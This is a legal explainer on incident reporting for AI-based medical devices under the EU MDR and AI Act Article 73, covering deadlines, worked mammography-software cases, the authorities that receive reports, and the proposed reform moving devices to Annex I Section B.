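The words "where applicable" in the AI Act could mean that the provider's reporting deadline runs from the moment the hospital knows of an incident, or they could refer only to cases in which the hospital has to report in the provider's place. The second reading is more plausible, because otherwise a two-day deadline could expire before the provider had heard of the incident. The Commission's draft also mostly counts from the provider's awareness, though one passage refers to "provider/deployer". A manufacturer can reduce the risk of missing the deadline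 by contractually requiring hospitals to report suspected incidents to it within a day.

Article 26(5) of the AI Act requires a deployer, such as a hospital, that identifies a serious incident to immediately inform first the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. In its draft, the Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the hospital has to take over the provider's obligations. The draft leaves unclear whether Article 73(10) also limits the hospital's duty to infringements of rights, so a hospital should tell the manufacturer about health incidents in any case.

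### Preserving the software while investigating

Under Article 73(6) of the AI Act, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system during an investigation in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Article 89 of the MDR contains a similar rule. Both rules are hard to follow for software, because a routine update can reach every hospital overnight and replace the version that caused the incident.

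Article 73(6) of the AI Act concerns alterations made as part of an investigation. The Commission's draft guidance would extend it to any change that could impair the authorities' assessment, including software updates, configuration changes, overwritten training data and modified log files. Under that reading, a scheduled update could break the rule even if it had nothing to do with the incident.

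Neither law requires the manufacturer to leave a dangerous fault in place. The manufacturer has to inform the authorities before altering the device, but Article 73(6) does not require their approval. Before any update, it should save the exact software version, its settings, the logs and the original images, so that investigators can reproduce the wrong output. It should also pause automatic updates at the affected hospitals until it has saved them. An update that corrects a dangerous fault is usually itself a field safety corrective action, which the MDR requires the manufacturer to report in advance except in urgent cases.

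### Case one: a missed cancer

Suppose a manufacturer first sold its mammography software in September 2028, so the AI Act applies to the software. The manufacturer becomes aware of an event on Thursday 1 March 2029. With the next day counted as day 1, the 2-day limit ends on 3 March, the 10-day limit on 11 March and the 15-day limit on 16 March. The first two dates fall on weekends. General EU rules on time limits may extend them to a working day, but it is safer not to rely on that.

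The event is a complaint from a hospital. The software gave a low score to a mammogram taken in October, the radiologist did not call the patient back, and doctors have now found that her cancer has spread. An early review of the October image suggests that the tumour was visible.

This is very probably a serious incident under the device rules, because the wrong score may have delayed treatment and the patient's health has seriously deteriorated. The manufacturer cannot wait for proof that earlier treatment would have prevented the spread before reporting it. The harm is to her health, so no AI Act report is due unless the case also involves an infringement of fundamental rights.

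**The report is due by 16 March if the deterioration was anticipated, and by 11 March if it was not.** The MDR does not define "unanticipated". Under MEDDEV 2.12-1, the Commission's guidance for the earlier device directives, the test was whether the manufacturer's risk analysis had covered the condition that led to the harm. A risk analysis for mammography software should include missed cancers that delay treatment, so 16 March probably applies. If the cause was a new fault, such as an update that assigned scores to the wrong patients, 11 March is the safer date. The deadline is also 11 March if the patient has died.

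### Case two: a shortfall in one patient group

Suppose the manufacturer's monitoring shows on 1 March that the software detected 30 of 40 cancers (75%) in women under 50, below the documented rate of 90%. No hospital has complained.

Under the MDR, each missed cancer that led or might have led to serious harm needs its own assessment. The decline could itself be a serious incident under the MDR, because it is a deterioration in performance that might lead to such harm. In that case the report is due by 16 March, or by 11 March if the manufacturer already knows of a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in a person's health. If the incidents are not serious, the trend reporting rules apply instead.

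**Under the AI Act, it is uncertain whether any report is due. If one is, the last date is 16 March, or 3 March for a widespread infringement.**

The first uncertainty is whether the software has infringed an obligation. The Charter prohibits age discrimination, but it applies mainly to EU institutions and member states, and EU legislation on age discrimination covers employment rather than health care. The shortfall may also have a medical explanation, since younger women tend to have denser breast tissue, which makes tumours harder to see. However, unrepresentative training data could breach Article 10 of the AI Act, which sets rules on data and bias partly to protect fundamental rights. The case for reporting would be stronger if the shortfall affected an ethnic minority, because the EU's Race Equality Directive covers health care and prohibits indirect discrimination.

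The draft guidance does not specify whether the scale of the shortfall depends on the number of extra missed cancers or the number of women examined. The software missed only six more cancers than expected, but it may have examined many thousands of women under 50. The guidance's biometric example supports reporting, because it also involves worse accuracy for one group, but there is no medical device example that would give the manufacturer a closer comparison.

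If the shortfall qualifies, the shorter deadline for widespread infringements may apply. These include unlawful acts that harm the collective interests of people in at least two member states other than the provider's own, and the Commission lists public health among those interests. A German manufacturer whose software had disadvantaged patients in France and Spain could therefore have only until 3 March to report.

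Unlike the MDR, Article 73 does not require a provider to report when in doubt. For the age shortfall, the manufacturer could reasonably decide not to report if it finds a medical explanation and no breach of Article 10, but it should record its reasons. If it suspects discrimination in several countries, the cautious course is to send an incomplete report by 3 March and keep investigating.

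## Which authority receives the report, and how the pending reform would change this

Vigilance reports and fundamental-rights reports follow different routes, even when they concern the same event. Both normally go to an authority in the country where the incident occurred, but whether the same office receives both depends on the country.

### Where a vigilance report goes

Manufacturers report serious incidents involving a device on a standard EU form, the manufacturer incident report (MIR). Version 7.3.1 became mandatory in November 2025. The form covers details of the manufacturer and the device, the hospital's or patient's account of the event, and the manufacturer's analysis. Manufacturers use the same form for an incomplete first report and the complete one that follows, marking each report as initial, follow-up or final.

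The form also requires standard codes for the device problem, the harm to the patient and the cause. The codes let authorities search for similar events across manufacturers, but these searches work only if manufacturers choose the codes carefully. If one company codes a missed tumour as a false negative result and another codes it as a general software problem, a search for either code will miss the other company's cases.

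The manufacturer sends the form to the competent authority of the member state where the incident occurred. If a German company's mammography software misses a cancer in Dublin, the report goes to the Irish authority. When similar incidents occur in several countries, one authority coordinates the assessment under Article 89 of the MDR, by default the one in the manufacturer's home country. The other authorities can still investigate and act on their own territory.

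EUDAMED, the EU database on medical devices, is meant to replace these separate submissions. The manufacturer would file each report once, and the database would pass it to the right authority. But the Commission is introducing EUDAMED in stages. Its decision of November 2025 made four modules mandatory from 28 May 2026:

- registration of companies
- registration of devices
- notified bodies and certificates
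- market surveillance

Manufacturers will have to report through EUDAMED's vigilance module starting six months after the Commission publishes a separate notice that the module works. Until then, they send the incident report form directly to the national authority, often through a national portal. They should check the Commission's EUDAMED page for the notice, because six months is a short time to connect a complaints system to a new database.

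### Where a fundamental-rights report goes

Under Article 73(10) of the AI Act, the manufacturer of an AI medical device sends a fundamental-rights report to the "national competent authority" that the member state has chosen for this purpose. That term means an authority designated under the Act, so the device authority qualifies only if the state has also given it a role under the Act. It has one by default, because Article 74(3) makes the authority that already supervises a Section A product its market surveillance authority under the AI Act as well. A state may choose a different authority if it ensures that the two coordinate.

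Member states assign AI Act supervision differently. Ireland has divided enforcement among its existing sector regulators, with the Health Products Regulatory Authority responsible for devices. Italy's Law 132 of 2025 gives the supervision of AI systems to the National Cybersecurity Agency. It makes an exception for financial regulators but not for the Ministry of Health, which handles device vigilance. The German government's bill of February 2026 makes the Federal Network Agency the general AI Act authority but leaves Section A products with their existing supervisors. For devices, the AI Act and vigilance reports could then go to different authorities, because a federal institute (BfArM) receives vigilance reports while state authorities inspect manufacturers.

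If the mammography software misses far more cancers in one ethnic group and some patients become seriously ill, the two reports would go to these offices:

| Country | Vigilance report | Fundamental-rights report |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Health Products Regulatory Authority | The same authority |
| Italy | Ministry of Health | Probably the National Cybersecurity Agency |
| Germany | BfArM | Possibly a state authority, if the final law does not name BfArM |

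These arrangements may change before the reporting duty begins for devices in August 2028. A manufacturer should therefore keep a list of who receives reports in each country where it sells, and confirm the list with the authorities shortly before that date.

EUDAMED has no module for fundamental-rights reports, and the AI Act's database holds registrations of Annex III systems, not incident reports. The Commission has published a draft reporting template for Article 73, but without a shared database, nothing automatically links a fundamental-rights report to the vigilance report on the same event. The manufacturer can link them by citing each report's reference number in the other. Otherwise, two offices may investigate the same fault without knowing about each other, and each may ask the manufacturer to preserve or change different things.

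### What happens after a fundamental-rights report

The market surveillance authority must inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. These bodies may want the manufacturer's documents, for example its comparison of detection rates across ethnic groups. Under Article 77, as amended by the AI Omnibus, they ask the market surveillance authority, which must provide access without undue delay and, where necessary, request the documents from the manufacturer or hospital.

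A rights body may still contact the manufacturer directly, because these bodies keep whatever powers they have under other laws (recital 36 of the AI Omnibus). For example, a data protection authority investigating leaked scans can still use its powers to demand information from the manufacturer.

### When the AI Office is involved

The AI Omnibus gave the AI Office, part of the European Commission, exclusive competence over AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Providers of high-risk systems of this kind report serious incidents to the AI Office. Products covered by Annex I are an exception, so if a company that develops a large language model also sells a diagnostic device based on it, national authorities remain responsible for the device. The exception covers both sections of Annex I and would still apply if the device regulations moved to Section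 B.

The Annex I exception in Article 75 does not cover AI systems integrated into very large online platforms and search engines, for which the AI Office is also exclusively competent. On the wording, a symptom checker that is a high-risk medical device and part of such a platform would fall under the AI Office, and its provider would have to report "any serious incidents" there. The same provision carries over paragraphs 2 to 9 of Article 73 but omits paragraph 10, which limits device reports to infringements of rights. Read literally, this would require the provider to report the same harm to health to both the AI Office and the device authority. That is probably an oversight, since it defeats the purpose of Article 73(10), but a company with such a product should ask the AI Office before August 2028.

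### What the proposed reform would change

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed reforming both device regulations, the MDR and the IVDR, in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), COM(2025) 1023. In *Medical devices*, written for the European Parliament's research service, Amand-Eeckhout (2026) noted that an evaluation had found that the current rules cause unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks. The proposal would move both regulations from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so the Act's Articles 72 and 73 would no longer apply directly to devices.

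Other AI Act provisions would also stop applying directly, including the hospital's duties under Article 26 to monitor the system and keep its logs, and Article 4a, which permits the use of sensitive data to detect bias. A manufacturer that relies on either would need a contract or another legal basis instead.

The proposal would also change vigilance and surveillance under the device regulations:

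| Subject | Now | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents unrelated to death, serious deterioration of health or a public health threat | 15 days | 30 days |
| Periodic safety update reports | At least yearly or every two years, depending on class | Less often |
| Clinical follow-up results | Separate evaluation report | Can go directly into the clinical evaluation report |
| Security incidents that do not threaten health | No report under device law | Report through EUDAMED to cybersecurity authorities |
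| Electronic systems for device data | In EUDAMED | Some may be outside EUDAMED |
| Coordination between national authorities | Authorities coordinate among themselves | Support from the European Medicines Agency |

The 30-day deadline seems to be meant for near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. If a manufacturer learned on 1 March that a second radiologist had caught a tumour the software missed, and the event was reportable, the deadline would move from 16 March to 31 March. The longer deadline would probably not apply if the patient's cancer had spread because the software missed it.

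The cybersecurity change would partly replace the reporting that the move to Section B removes. If attackers stole thousands of patients' scans without affecting care, the manufacturer would no longer report the theft under Article 73, but it would probably have to report it as a security incident through EUDAMED. The change would not cover unequal accuracy between ethnic groups, which would reach the authorities only if it met the tests for vigilance or trend reporting.

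The proposal would also put some software in a lower risk class. The manufacturer of software that drops to class I would generally have no duties under Articles 72 and 73, even if devices stay in Section A of Annex I.

### Why the comparison with machinery matters

The AI Omnibus moved machinery to Section B and required the Commission to reflect Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act in machinery law. Makers of AI-controlled machines will therefore still have monitoring and reporting duties, but under machinery law.

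The device proposal has a weaker provision. Under its recital 23, the Commission "may" set specific AI requirements where needed, taking into account Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which covers matters such as data quality and human oversight. The recital does not mention Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different chapter. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, a new Article 5(8) of the MDR would require the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts acts under the regulation. It would not oblige the Commission to adopt any such acts.

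The difference matters more for reporting than for monitoring. Losing Article 72 would remove only the few monitoring elements that device surveillance doesn't already cover, but device law has no equivalent of the fundamental-rights report.

### The vote of 3 December 2026 and the remaining steps

Parliament had already supported the move to Section B by a large majority on 26 March 2026, during the AI Omnibus negotiations, Medical Device Network reported. After the final deal left devices in Section A, Gleiss Lutz concluded in May that the move would not happen. However, the device reform is a separate bill, which the AI Omnibus did not withdraw.

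Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on the reform on 3 December 2026. The committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some additions, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, a German association whose members test and certify products, responded to the vote the same day by criticising exemptions from the AI Act. This criticism suggests that the move to Section B is still in the text.

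The committee's vote does not change the law, because Parliament as a whole still has to confirm its negotiating position and then agree on a text with the Council. The two institutions have equal power under the ordinary legislative procedure, according to the European Parliament's summary of the file. The Council did not accept the move in the AI Omnibus deal, so its position is probably the main obstacle.

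If the reform takes effect before 2 August 2028 and still includes the move, Articles 72 and 73 may never apply to devices in practice. If it takes effect later, manufacturers of new devices could have to comply with both articles for a few months or years until it does.

### The arguments for and against moving devices to Section B

Supporters of the move argue that the AI Act adds a second set of definitions, deadlines and possibly authorities for products that device law already covers. For example, if a device is less accurate for some patient groups than for others, its manufacturer may face two different deadlines while still unsure whether the AI Act applies at all. The European Commission argues that such overlaps could stifle innovation. According to Medical Device Network, many stakeholders wanted the AI rules placed directly in the device regulations so that manufacturers could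 see how the requirements fit together.

Industry groups support the wider reform. MedTech Europe's *Revision proposal is first step towards fixing Europe’s complex Medical Devices* (2025) blamed the current regulations for certification bottlenecks, reduced product availability and pressure on small companies. The Commission estimates that the whole package would save more than €3 billion a year. That figure covers every simplification measure the Commission could quantify, so it does not show how much the AI Act alone costs device makers.

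The TÜV-Verband warned that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from testing and so have an interest in keeping the requirements, but the proposal would reduce several safeguards at once. For most medium-risk devices, notified bodies would examine the technical documentation of only one representative product in a group, and they could carry out some surveillance audits only every two years. Periodic safety reports would also become less frequent. With fewer checks, more would depend on the manufacturer's own monitoring, and the AI Act's monitoring rules would no longer apply.

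The reform should also concern patients and consumers, because software that works well on average can still fail a minority. Of the two reports, only the fundamental-rights report is designed to alert equality bodies to such failures. These bodies would keep their own powers but would no longer receive notice through Article 73 or documents through Article 77. Consumer organisations sent only one of the 427 submissions to the Commission's call for evidence, while companies and business associations sent 260.

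There is a fairly strong case for removing duplication in monitoring, but a weak one in incident reporting. Article 73(10) already prevents manufacturers from having to report the same harm to health twice, and the reports still required under Article 73 mostly cover information that vigilance does not collect. Lawmakers could move devices to Section B and still have that information reported by copying the instruction they wrote for machinery.

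### What to prepare under either outcome

Most of the work is the same whichever way the reform goes, because vigilance and surveillance under the device regulations continue in both cases.

| Task | If devices stay in Section A | If devices move to Section B |
|---|---|---|
| Incident assessment | Ask about both health and fundamental rights | Ask about health, and check data protection, equality and security rules separately |
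| Recipients | One list for vigilance, another for Article 73 | One list for vigilance, plus cybersecurity authorities |
| Monitoring plan | Device plan with an AI Act annex | Device plan, with the useful parts of the annex moved into it |
| Hospital contracts | Add to the hospital's duties under Article 26 | Replace those duties entirely |
| Comparison of patient groups | Needed for both laws | Still needed to judge benefit and risk |

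Manufacturers should write each hospital contract as if Article 26 did not exist, so that the contract's terms on logs, diagnoses and incident reports work under either version of the law. Staff should be able to change the deadlines and recipients set in the complaints system, since the reform could alter both.

Manufacturers of in vitro diagnostics need to make the same preparations. Trevino pointed out in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that public debate has concentrated on the MDR, although the changes to the IVDR have the same legal force. The IVDR changes include the 30-day deadline and the new security reports.

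A manufacturer can reasonably postpone expensive work that only Article 73 requires, such as software for filing reports in every member state, until Parliament and the Council reach a deal. It should not wait for a deal to prepare the AI Act annex to its monitoring plan, because new high-risk devices will need the annex from August 2028 and the negotiations have no fixed end date. If there is no deal by September 2027, when the Commission's monitoring template is due, the manufacturer should finish preparing on the assumption that devices will stay in Section A.
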